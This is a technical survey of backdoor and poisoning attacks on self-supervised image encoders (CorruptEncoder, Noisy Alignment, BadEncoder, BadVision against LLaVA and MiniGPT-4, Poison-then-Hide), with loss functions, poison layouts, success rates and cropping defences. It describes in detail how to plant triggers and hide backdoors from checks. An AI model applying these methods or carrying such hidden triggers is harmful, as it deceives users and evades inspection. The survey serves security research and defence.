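Liu and colleagues had already exploited cropping in PoisonedEncoder, an attack that makes classifiers mislabel specific, unaltered target images. They join a target image to a reference image, side by side or one above the other, and shrink the result to the usual size. When one crop falls on each half, training makes the features of the two halves more similar. With an encoder trained on CIFAR10, the average cosine similarity between the target image and the reference images was 0.18 without the attack and 0.69 with it. Using only one of the four possible arrangements succeeded in four to six trials out of ten, while mixing all four succeeded in eight.

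The attack becomes a backdoor when triggered images from other classes replace the chosen image. The experiment used 50 reference images of airplanes, 500 images of other things and a 10 × 10 pixel trigger, and it poisoned 1% of CIFAR10. A downstream classifier for STL10 then labeled an average of 96.54% of triggered images "airplane" over ten runs.

Joined pictures also occur naturally on the web, so the poison does not look suspicious by itself. But Zhang and colleagues saw two weaknesses. First, each reference image brings its own background, and if the same few backgrounds recur in hundreds of poisoned images, the encoder may associate the trigger with, say, a grey wall instead of the dog in front of it. Second, the layout was a guess, because nobody had worked out which arrangement is most likely to produce a pair of crops with the trigger in one and the object in the other.

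### The geometry of a crop pair

To make a poisoned image for CorruptEncoder, the attacker

1. cuts the object out of a reference image, after tracing its outline by hand,
2. picks an unrelated background, such as a photo of a street, and rescales or crops it to a chosen size,
3. pastes the object at one end and the trigger in the space that remains.

The object can go on the left, right, top or bottom, and the attacker chooses among these at random.

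During training, the program crops the image twice. Call the crops V₁ and V₂ and suppose that both are squares of side s. With o for the object and e for the trigger, Zhang and colleagues define

$$p_1(s)=\Pr[\,V_1\subset o,\ V_1\cap e=\varnothing\,],\qquad p_2(s)=\Pr[\,V_2\supset e,\ V_2\cap o=\varnothing\,]$$

So p₁ is the probability that the first crop lies entirely within the object, and p₂ is the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. The two conditions differ because part of a dog still looks like a dog, whereas the encoder has to see all of the small trigger to learn its pattern. If s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and S, the shorter side of the background, the overall probability of a useful pair is

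$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

The attacker wants p to be as large as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about maximizing p, stated here for the case where the object is on the left.

- **Theorem 1.** For any background at least as large as the object, p is highest when the object is in the left corner and the trigger is at the centre of the remaining rectangle.
- **Theorem 2.** With these positions, and for any background width, p is highest when the background is exactly as tall as the object.

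They found no formula for the best background width, so they calculated p numerically. It peaked when the background was about twice as wide as the object.

A worked case shows where the numbers come from. Put a 100 × 100 object at the left of a 200 × 100 background and a 40 × 40 trigger at the centre of the right half. The top left corner of a crop of side s can be anywhere in a rectangle of (200 − s) × (100 − s). For the crop to stay inside the object, that corner has to be in a square of side 100 − s, so

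$$p_1(s)=\frac{(100-s)^2}{(200-s)(100-s)}=\frac{100-s}{200-s}$$

A crop can contain the trigger only if s is above 40, and its corner then has s − 40 pixels of freedom in each direction. Up to s = 70 this gives

$$p_2(s)=\frac{(s-40)^2}{(200-s)(100-s)}$$

When s is above 70, the crop reaches the edges of the right half before it cuts off the trigger. Its position can therefore vary by 100 − s in each direction, and p₂ equals p₁.

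| Side of the crop | p₁ | p₂ | p₁ × p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| 70 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.053 |
| 80 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.028 |

Smaller crops tend to miss part of the trigger, and larger ones rarely fit inside one half. Integrating over all crop sizes gives a p of about 0.011. Pairs in which the two crops swap roles are just as useful, so the share of useful pairs doubles to about 2%. At that rate, 650 poisoned images would produce around 2,800 useful pairs over 200 passes through the data.

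Making the background too narrow reduces p much more than making it too wide. If the background in this example is 300 pixels wide, p falls by half. At 150 pixels, p drops to about 0.0001, because a crop around the 40-pixel trigger has to fit into a strip only 50 pixels wide. The limited experiments by Zhang and colleagues agree with the calculation. Among the widths they tried, the attack success rate was highest at twice the object's width.

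### Results with three reference images

Zhang and colleagues trained encoders with MoCo v2 on ImageNet100-A, a random hundred ImageNet classes, and poisoned 0.5% of the images. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder each used three reference images. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, used 650 images of the target class, including duplicates when the downstream dataset had too few. The table shows attack success rates for linear probes, averaged over three runs. ImageNet100-B contains a different hundred classes, Pets contains cat and dog breeds, and Flowers 102 kinds of flower.

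| Attack | ImageNet100-A | ImageNet100-B | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet100-B it was 60.8% with the clean encoder and 61.2% with the backdoored one, and on the other three tasks the difference was at most 1.1 points in either direction. PoisonedEncoder's success rate on ImageNet100-B varied widely with the target class. It was 61% for the Komondor, a dog breed, but 7.3% for the Rottweiler, where CorruptEncoder reached 90.6%. This is consistent with the encoder sometimes associating the trigger with the background of the reference images, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

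CorruptEncoder has a weakness of its own. Pulling the trigger and the object together moves both, and the object's feature vector can drift away from the rest of its class. If the probe then misclassifies the object, it misclassifies the triggered images too. A variant called CorruptEncoder+ counters the drift by aiming for

$$\max\ \big[\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o,f_e)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o,f_{cls})\,\big]$$

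where f_o, f_e and f_cls are the feature vectors of the object, the trigger and the centre of the target class. The attacker cannot add this formula to somebody else's training program. What the attacker can do is spend some of the poisoned images on joining a reference image to another picture of the target class, and the share spent this way sets λ. With five extra pictures and a fifth of the poison, the success rate on Pets rose from 72.1% to 93.6%, and on ImageNet100-B it rose from 89.9% to 97.8%. Spending three fifths of the poison brought the Pets figure back down to 88.4%, presumably because too few images were left to teach the trigger.

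The same reasoning improves the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis. Their false captions pull triggered pictures towards the name of the target class, which helps little if the encoder has rarely seen that name with a matching picture. Zhang and colleagues used triggered pictures in half of their poisoned pairs and pictures of real objects from the class in the other half, all with captions that included the class name. They poisoned 0.1% of 500,000 pairs and tested linear probes. For "street sign" and "ski mask", both attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time. For Rottweiler, Komondor and lorikeet, the original attack succeeded 0%, 0% and 0.1% of the time, and the new one 57%, 60.9% and 89%. This may also explain why the backdoor did not affect linear probes on some of Carlini and Terzis's models, since moving triggered pictures towards a caption affects a probe only if pictures of the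 class are also near that caption.

### Noisy Alignment

Chen and colleagues asked why poisoning was still weaker than attacks such as BadEncoder, in which the attacker controls the training. Those attacks take unrelated pictures, add the trigger and directly push their feature vectors towards a reference image's. Let u be the reference vector, scaled to length 1, and v the vector of the triggered picture. Chen and colleagues split v into a part along u, of length α = v · u, and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. Then

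$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

If α is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the cosine is 0.6. Either doubling α or halving the remainder raises it to 0.83. In a triggered photo of a panda, the remainder holds what the encoder still represents of the panda and the trees behind it. Chen and colleagues call removing this remainder noise compression. They hypothesise that earlier poisoning attacks trained the encoder to recognise the trigger but not to ignore everything around it, so the panda could outweigh the trigger at test time.

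These two goals are not independent in the algebra, since the cosine depends only on the ratio of α to the remainder. CorruptEncoder also places its trigger on an unrelated scene, so training on its crops should also produce some compression. In practice, Noisy Alignment, the attack Chen and colleagues propose, differs in degree because it surrounds the trigger with a complete ordinary picture.

They first tested such pairs under ideal conditions, giving the training program a triggered picture as one view and a reference image as the other. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the success rate was 97.3%, about the same as BadEncoder's 97.1%. A real poisoner cannot choose the pairs, so the remaining problem was to make random cropping produce them.

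The solution is close to PoisonedEncoder's backdoor version. The attacker joins a reference image to an equally large picture with the trigger on it. Chen and colleagues then look for the layout that maximises

$$p_{\text{joint}}=\frac{1}{S-l}\int_{l}^{S}p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,p_3(s)\,ds$$

where l is the side of the trigger. They number the crops the other way round from Zhang and colleagues. Here p₁ is the probability that one crop contains the trigger and stays inside the triggered picture, p₂ that the other stays inside the reference image, and p₃ that the crops do not overlap. Their two theorems put the reference image in a corner, the triggered picture directly beside it, the trigger at the centre of its picture, and no spare canvas anywhere. For pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, this is exactly the layout of the worked case above. Crops that stay in separate halves cannot overlap anyway, so the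 third condition changes little. The novelty is mainly in what fills the two halves.

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. BLTO uses a neural network to generate its triggers.

| Training method | SSL-Backdoor | CorruptEncoder+ | BLTO | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 55.1% | 45.1% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 20.4% | 77.6% | 71.4% |
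| SimSiam | 51.2% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 97.1% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 42.1% | 51.0% | 64.8% |

BLTO is ahead with BYOL, but its triggers also mislead clean encoders, and correcting for this lowers its figure to 47.1%. CorruptEncoder+ was at a disadvantage because it used only the few reference images its inventors had published, while Noisy Alignment used about 650, as many as its poisoned images. On CIFAR10, Noisy Alignment's success rose with the number of reference images up to around 1,000. The table therefore supports Noisy Alignment as the better attack when the attacker has many pictures of the target class, but it doesn't show which attack is better with only three.

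With MoCo v2, the attack's success rate rose from 0.2% with a 10 × 10 trigger to 53.4% with a 30 × 30 trigger and 98.7% with a 100 × 100 trigger. The rate was about 98% when all poisoned images used one fixed layout and 84.8% when they used a random mix of four. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that mixing layouts helped PoisonedEncoder. The attack still worked, though less well, when the reference images came from outside the training distribution. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 77.1% with reference images from other ImageNet classes and 59.0% with images from STL10.

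### Why the figures for CorruptEncoder disagree

Zhang and colleagues reported a 96.2% success rate for their CorruptEncoder attack, but Chen and colleagues got only 55.1% with CorruptEncoder+, a version meant to be stronger, using the same training method and a similar dataset. Longer training may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data and measured success at the end, whereas Zhang and colleagues stopped at 200. In three CorruptEncoder runs that Chen and colleagues tracked, success rose to between 60% and 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes, then often declined. They suspect that later training spreads feature vectors more evenly and weakens the link between trigger and object.

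In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) independently tested six poisoning attacks in one set-up to see whether dataset owners could use them to mark their data. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR10, with "truck" as the target, and trained for 600 epochs. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder had success rates of about 10%, chance level for ten classes, with all four training methods. Noisy Alignment exceeded 88% with all four. On ImageNet-100, it came close to 100% with three of them and reached about 85% with MoCo v2, so its results have held up outside the group that invented it.

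Dai and colleagues attribute the two failures to the presence of the target class in the training data, arguing that the many clean trucks keep the encoder from linking the trigger to the class. This is hard to reconcile with the original results. CorruptEncoder did best on ImageNet100-A, where the encoder's training data and the user's task had the same classes. PoisonedEncoder's backdoor version reached 96.54% with "airplane" as the target, and CIFAR10 contains many airplanes. The long training run is a more plausible explanation for CorruptEncoder's failure. For PoisonedEncoder, Dai and colleagues describe only the original attack, which has no trigger. If that is the version they ran, it could not have succeeded on triggered images.

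### What happens when the crops change

If these attacks depend on one crop containing the object and the other the trigger, they should fail when training no longer produces such pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing how MoCo v2 makes its views. The results below are for CorruptEncoder on ImageNet100-B.

| Change to training | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Attack success rate, backdoored encoder |
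|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 89.9% |
| No random cropping | 32.4% | 2.0% |
| Cropping only, no other alterations | 44.2% | 69.3% |
| Localized cropping | 56.2% | 0.9% |

Without random cropping the attack disappears, since a clean encoder trained the same way has a rate of 2.2%. But clean accuracy also falls by almost half, and an encoder that poor might fail to learn a backdoor for other reasons. The third row makes this less likely, because dropping blur, colour changes and the other alterations also damages the encoder badly, but most of the backdoor remains.

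Zhang and colleagues' localized cropping defence is the most informative test. It takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by 20%, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. The two crops are then close together, so they tend to both show the object, both show the trigger, or both show neither. The attack success rate drops to 0.9%, the same as for a clean encoder trained with localized cropping, and clean accuracy falls by less than five points.

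CorruptEncoder evidently depends on the rare pairs of crops that separate the object from the trigger, because the attack fails under localized cropping even though that defense still allows views containing both. This also rules out the explanation that the encoder learns the link from seeing the two together, as it does in SSL-Backdoor, although many ordinary crops of a poisoned image include both.

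The defence depends on keeping the enlargement small. With an enlargement of 30%, the attack's success rate is 17.1%. At 50%, clean accuracy recovers to 61.0%, but the success rate rises to 84.1%. A provider therefore cannot regain the lost accuracy without making the attack effective again. Nearby crops make the matching task easier, so the encoder learns less from them.

Chen and colleagues tried a cruder defence against their own attack, raising the minimum crop area from 20% to 80% of the image. Each half of a Noisy Alignment image covers 50% of it, so every crop then includes parts of both halves. The attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. With random cropping turned off, the success rate was 0.9% and clean accuracy was 36.1%. Of these defences, localized cropping reduces accuracy the least, but no one has reported how it performs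 against Noisy Alignment.

### A trigger in one view, with and without the object in the other

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment rely on pairs of views in which only one view contains the trigger. This seems to contradict the SSL-Backdoor experiment, in which Saha and colleagues put the trigger in only one of the two views and their attack nearly stopped working.

One possible explanation, which neither group tested, is that the encoder in the SSL-Backdoor experiment could ignore the trigger because both views still showed the object and could be matched on that. In a separated pair from CorruptEncoder, one view shows a dog and the other shows a trigger on a street scene. Ignoring the trigger would leave almost nothing to match, so the encoder has to give the trigger a feature vector like the dog's.

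Chen and colleagues similarly argue for keeping the crops apart because, if both views share content the attacker didn't intend, the encoder can rely on that content as a shortcut and neglect the trigger. Their test under ideal conditions is the best evidence for the inference. In that test, too, the trigger was in only one view, but the other view was a different picture, and the success rate was 97.3%. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of pictures that carried the trigger. A cleaner test would repeat the SSL-Backdoor experiment with the dog painted out of the triggered view, which should raise the success rate again if the inference is right.

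The same reasoning suggests that a provider who adopted localized cropping might stop CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+ but still be open to SSL-Backdoor, an older and simpler attack. SSL-Backdoor works when the trigger and the object appear together in both views, and taking the crops close to each other makes that more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested their defence only against the two CorruptEncoder attacks.

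## Fine-tuning a released encoder so that triggered images match a reference image

An attacker who already has a trained encoder can train it directly to link the trigger to the target class, whereas a poisoner can only prepare images and hope that somebody else's training creates the link. Jia and colleagues took this direct approach in BadEncoder, which they released in 2021 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of a clean encoder until any triggered image gets nearly the same feature vector as one picture of the target class, then publishes the copy.

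### The three loss terms

Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the copy, r the reference image, e the trigger and D the shadow dataset. For one target class and one reference image, the loss terms are

$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

and the attacker looks for the f′ that minimises

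$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

The minus signs turn high similarity into low loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. Jia and colleagues set both weights to 1.

L₀ plants the backdoor by pulling the embeddings of triggered images and the reference image together. Both embeddings come from f′, so training can lower L₀ by moving either or both. L₁ keeps the reference image's embedding at its original position, where a downstream classifier is likely to assign it to the target class. L₂ keeps the embeddings of ordinary images where they were, so that classifiers built on f′ stay accurate.

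L₂ is stricter than necessary for users who train their own classifiers. If f′ rotated the whole feature space, those users would train on the rotated vectors and notice nothing. But a zero-shot classifier would fail, because the attacker does not change the text encoder, and the text vectors would no longer line up with the image vectors. For this reason, Jia and colleagues compare each image's vector from f′ with its vector from the original encoder.

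### From a clean encoder to a backdoored one

The attacker starts with f′ equal to f and repeats three steps:

1. draw a batch of shadow images and make a triggered copy of each,
2. compute the three loss terms, using f only for comparison,
3. change the weights of f′ slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

Jia and colleagues trained f′ for 200 passes through the shadow dataset. They froze its batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. In L₁ they gave f′ a randomly altered copy of the reference image, which probably helps to keep the embeddings of close variants from shifting too.

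An invented example shows what each term prevents. Suppose shadow images have an average cosine similarity of 0.20 to a picture of a truck under the clean encoder, and adding a white square in the corner hardly changes this. The table compares four possible versions of f′, with both weights at 1.

| Version of f′ | Triggered image and reference | Reference and its original vector | Clean image and its original vector | Total loss |
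|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.20 |
| Successful backdoor | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −2.90 |
| Reference image has drifted | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.97 | −2.32 |
| Every image gets the truck's vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −2.20 |

In the unchanged copy, L₁ and L₂ are already at their minimum, so L₀ causes almost all of the early changes. The other two terms begin to matter when those changes alter the vectors of the reference image or the clean images. The lowest possible total is −3. The formulas don't prevent a large network from coming close to it, since triggered and clean images are different inputs and can get different vectors.

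If the attacker leaves out L₁, the second and third rows have the same loss, −1.92, so minimizing the loss does not favor the working backdoor. If the attacker leaves out L₂, the last row has the lowest possible loss, −2, but that encoder is useless because it gives a truck, a cat and a triggered cat the same vector.

### Main results and what each term contributes

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR10 or STL10. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels that covered about a tenth of a 32 × 32 image, in the bottom right corner. They took one reference image from the web and used 50,000 of the encoder's training images as the shadow dataset.

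| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.84% | 82.27% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.50% | 69.32% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.14% | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 76.12% | 76.63% | 95.04% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 55.35% | 65.59% | 97.64% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 86.77% | 86.55% | 98.51% |

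Except on SVHN, clean accuracy changed by less than one point, and the baseline success rate with a clean encoder was below 13%. The older latent backdoor did far worse on the CIFAR10-trained encoder. Its success rate never exceeded 24.16%, even when Jia and colleagues gave it half the test images from the non-target classes as labelled training data.

They also removed the loss terms one at a time, using the CIFAR10-trained encoder and STL10 as the downstream task.

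| Term removed | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L₀ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ (the reference stays in place) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ (clean images stay in place) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L₀, there is no backdoor, and the attack success rate is close to the 10.38% measured with a clean encoder. Without L₁, the attack succeeds a little more than half the time. This second result is consistent with the drift in the invented example, where triggered images still match the reference image, but the reference image may no longer be classified as the target class.

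L₂ is meant to preserve clean accuracy, but the last row shows that the attack also depends on it. Jia and colleagues explain that without L₂ the downstream classifier becomes less accurate and misclassifies the reference image. Triggered images have almost the same vector as the reference image, so the classifier gives them the same wrong label. The encoder did not collapse as completely as the one in the last row of the invented example, since 50% accuracy is well above chance for ten classes. But the attack needs the classifier to label the reference image correctly, so an attacker has a reason to keep the encoder accurate even if nobody tests it.

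Too much weight on L₂ also harms the attack. The success rate begins to fall when λ₂ rises above about 1, whereas λ₁ can be as high as 10 without reducing it. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of images involved, since L₁ applies to a single image and hardly restricts the encoder, while L₂ restricts its behavior on the whole shadow dataset.

### Shadow images from another domain, and smaller triggers

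A third party who downloads an encoder may not have the images it was trained on. Jia and colleagues therefore tried shadow datasets of 10,000 images drawn from the CIFAR10 training images, the CIFAR10 test images (which the encoder had never seen) and the food photographs in Food101.

| Downstream task | CIFAR10 training images | CIFAR10 test images | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.19% | 97.52% | 93.27% |
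| SVHN | 98.30% | 98.06% | 84.80% |
| STL10 | 99.55% | 99.43% | 98.15% |

Whether the fine-tuning images came from the encoder's pre-training data made almost no difference to the attack success rate. Using food images instead lowered the rate by about one percentage point on STL10 and more than thirteen on SVHN. The SVHN result is even weaker than it looks, because a clean encoder already sends 37.53% of triggered digits to the target class.

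Jia and colleagues report that the attack works well once the shadow dataset is larger than about 20% of the pre-training data, which for CIFAR10 means 10,000 images. The number of images probably matters more than the share, because about 13,000 images, or 1% of ImageNet, were enough for the attack on Google's encoder.

The trigger size the attack needs depends on both the encoder and the task. With the CIFAR10-trained encoder, the attack reached a high success rate at 3 × 3 pixels for SVHN, 5 × 5 for STL10 and 10 × 10 for GTSRB. With the STL10-trained encoder, 3 × 3 pixels were enough for GTSRB. No trigger size reduced clean accuracy. The trigger's pattern mattered little, and a random one worked as well as the white square.

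### Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP

Small encoders trained for an experiment might be easier to alter than released ones, so Jia and colleagues also attacked two public models, a SimCLR encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of CLIP. They enlarged the trigger to 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the area of a 224 × 224 image. They had no access to CLIP's training data and used the CIFAR10 training images as the shadow dataset.

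| Encoder and classifier | Task | Clean accuracy, clean → backdoored encoder | Attack success rate, clean → backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained | GTSRB | 76.53% → 78.42% | 5.47% → 98.93% |
| Google, trained | STL10 | 95.66% → 95.68% | 10.24% → 99.99% |
| Google, trained | SVHN | 72.55% → 73.77% | 32.28% → 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained | GTSRB | 82.36% → 82.14% | 5.37% → 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained | STL10 | 97.09% → 96.69% | 10.00% → 99.81% |
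| CLIP, trained | SVHN | 70.60% → 70.27% | 20.79% → 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.83% → 29.84% | 1.96% → 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60% → 92.80% | 10.08% → 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73% → 11.16% | 53.55% → 100.00% |

The attack also works on zero-shot classifiers, although the attacker doesn't modify the text encoder or use any captions. CLIP already places the embedding of a truck picture near that of the sentence "A photo of a truck". L₁ keeps the reference image's embedding there, and L₀ moves the embeddings of triggered images close to it. In some models that Carlini and Terzis backdoored with false captions, the zero-shot classifier was vulnerable but the linear probe was unaffected. BadEncoder targets the embedding of a real image instead of a caption, which may be why it works on both kinds of classifier.

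Of the three zero-shot classifiers, only the one for STL10 is accurate enough that somebody might use it. The other two have clean accuracies of 30% and 12%. STL10 also shows the largest loss of clean accuracy in the table, 1.8 points, possibly because a zero-shot classifier cannot adapt to small shifts in the image vectors, whereas a trained one can.

### Why accuracy on house numbers rose

On SVHN, the backdoored encoders were about ten points more accurate than the clean ones, even when the attack targeted a different dataset. When Jia and colleagues aimed the CIFAR10-trained encoder's backdoor at GTSRB or STL10, accuracy on SVHN rose from 58.50% to 68.93% and 68.68%, respectively. They suspect this happens because many SVHN images show distracting digits beside the labeled one, and fine-tuning happens to give the encoder better features for such images.

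Later experiments also suggest that the gain in clean accuracy comes from the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran BadEncoder with several inconspicuous triggers on a CIFAR10-trained encoder whose clean accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of digits, was 61.52%. With two Instagram colour filters as triggers, accuracy rose to 68.49% and 68.95%, even though the backdoor mostly failed, with attack success rates of only 22.13% and 30.91%. Fine-tuning does not always help, since accuracy fell to 54.79% with a trigger that slightly warps the image. In the same tests, DRUPE, a later attack that also fine-tunes the encoder, raised accuracy to 76.02%.

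L₂ allows such changes for two reasons. It constrains the features of only the shadow images, which come from CIFAR10 and show animals and vehicles but no house numbers. It also uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of feature vectors but not their length, and a trained classifier may respond to both.

Accuracy on SVHN also rose with the size of the shadow dataset, from between 60% and 62% with 10,000 images to about 69% with 50,000. Jia and colleagues attribute this to dataset size, but at 200 passes and 256 images per batch, the larger dataset also means about 39,000 weight updates instead of 7,800. The additional fine-tuning could produce the same result. A useful control would be to fine-tune a clean encoder for equally long with L₂ alone and test it on SVHN.

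The effect nearly disappears on the released encoders, with a gain of 1.2 points for Google's and a loss of 0.3 for CLIP. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned these at lower learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³. Still, the SVHN results show that a backdoored encoder can pass an accuracy check on three tasks and behave quite differently from the original on a fourth. The usual claim that BadEncoder preserves clean accuracy therefore applies only to the tasks that somebody has tested.

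### What this attacker needs, compared with a poisoner

| | Poisoning the training data | Fine-tuning a released encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Part of the training images, and for some attacks their captions | The encoder's weights, and a way to get people to download the altered copy |
| Pictures of the target class | Three in CorruptEncoder, about 650 in SSL-Backdoor | One, if the user's classifier recognises it |
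| Unlabelled images | Backgrounds or other pictures, in some attacks | About 10,000 or more |
| Control over training | None | Complete control of the fine-tuning, none of the user's classifier |
| Testing the backdoor in advance | Only on a substitute model | On the very encoder that users will download |
| People at risk | Users of any encoder trained on the data | Users of the altered copy |

In every poisoning attack, the attacker has to work without control over training. In CTRL, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the attacker controls only a tiny share of the data. SSL-Backdoor had almost no effect on encoders trained with Jigsaw and RotNet, as Saha and colleagues had expected, and CorruptEncoder fails if the provider changes the cropping. BadEncoder's loss does not include the encoder's original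 training task, so the attacker can ignore how the provider cropped, masked or captioned the images.

Attackers who fine-tune the encoder themselves usually succeed more often than those who only poison its training data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR10, the poisoning attack CTRL succeeded between 61.9% and 85.3% of the time, depending on the training method, while their own fine-tuning attack succeeded at least 99.99% of the time. They point out that the two kinds of attacker have different powers. Poisoning attacks have since become stronger. On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues report that Noisy Alignment improved on the success rates of earlier poisoning attacks by between 1.2% and 45.9%.

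For an attacker who fine-tunes a released encoder, persuading people to use the altered copy is harder than the technical work. Users can detect such a copy by checking whether their download matches the provider's file, but this check doesn't detect a backdoor from poisoned training data. Poisoned images can also affect several encoders if different companies train on the same dataset.

### Later changes to the objective

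Jia and colleagues kept the white square for simplicity and left joint optimisation of the trigger and encoder to future work. Several later attacks optimise both. One of them, INACTIVE by Zhang and colleagues, keeps BadEncoder's three loss terms with equal weights and alternates between updating the encoder and updating a network that produces the trigger. Its success rate averaged 99.09% over six pairs of datasets.

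TransTroj, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, changes the target as well. The attacker computes the clean encoder's vectors for about ten reference images and averages them. This average, r̄, stays fixed, and the loss has two terms:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus e),\bar r\big)-\frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

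Because r̄ is fixed, training cannot lower the loss by moving the reference towards the triggered images, so L₁ is no longer needed to prevent this. To reduce how much the encoder must learn during fine-tuning, the attacker also searches, before changing any weights, for a faint pattern that already moves images towards r̄ in the clean encoder. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255.

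Wang and colleagues tested the attacks when a user fine-tunes the whole model for 20 epochs, rather than just training a classifier on top. Across three networks pre-trained on ImageNet and six tasks each, BadEncoder's success rate was below 10% in 13 of 18 cases, while TransTroj's was never below 91%. Part of TransTroj's success may come from the trigger pattern itself rather than the altered weights. Applying the same pattern to a model fine-tuned from the clean encoder would test this, but their comparison of the attacks does not include that baseline.

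Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, adapted the approach to chatbots that accept images. The language model in LLaVA receives images through a frozen CLIP encoder, and the one in MiniGPT-4 through a frozen EVA encoder, which was trained by masking. These chatbots use the encoder's detailed internal output, which can exceed 40,000 numbers, so the attacker has to match far more than a short feature vector. The attack, BadVision, also fixes the target at the clean encoder's output and optimises a faint trigger before fine-tuning the encoder. A further loss term trains the encoder to ignore other faint patterns, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. An attack counts as successful if the chatbot's caption mentions the main subject of the target picture, a cat lying on a carpet.

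| Attack | CLIP with LLaVA | EVA with MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, clean encoder | 10–53% | 0–3% |
| BadEncoder | 0–4% | 99–100% |
| BadVision | 100% | 98–99% |

The ranges cover five image collections. The top row shows a universal adversarial attack with the same limit on brightness changes as BadVision. Comparing the two suggests that most of BadVision's success comes from tampering with the encoder.

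BadEncoder failed on CLIP, even though Jia and colleagues had reported 99% success rates. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP, the smaller of their two encoders, could not learn the backdoor and keep its normal function at the same time. Their measurements fit this explanation. The average similarity between clean images' new and original features was only about 0.55, compared with 0.95 for BadVision, and LLaVA performed badly even on images without the trigger. The attack and the encoder's normal function had also failed together when Jia and colleagues removed L₂ in an ablation. Here L₂ was present, but it did not keep the clean images' features close to the originals. The chatbots' much longer features probably made the task harder than it had been in the classification tests.

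The attack does not always need an accurate encoder. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor for visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves a pre-trained model unchanged and learns a small alteration to its input images. The attack's loss also has three terms, but training with the trigger term alone gave a 100% success rate, about 83 points above the baseline. The other two terms only helped preserve accuracy. For CLIP's image encoder, the attacker can replace the clean-image term with CLIP's own contrastive loss and keep the text encoder fixed.

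Poison-then-Hide, which Jin and colleagues released in November 2026, gives up feature matching altogether. After optimising the trigger, the attacker trains the model on labelled images from a task like the user's, with correct labels for clean images and the target class for triggered ones. Two more terms keep the model's outputs and weights near the originals, much as L₂ does in BadEncoder. A second round of training then hides the backdoor. For each triggered image, the attacker adds the penalty

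$$\max\Big(0,\;2+z_t-\max_{k\neq t}z_k\Big)$$

where z_t is the model's score for the target class and the z_k are its scores for the other classes. If the target scores 5 and the best alternative scores 4, the penalty is 3. It reaches zero when some other class leads by at least 2, so the released model does not predict the target class. The user's own fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

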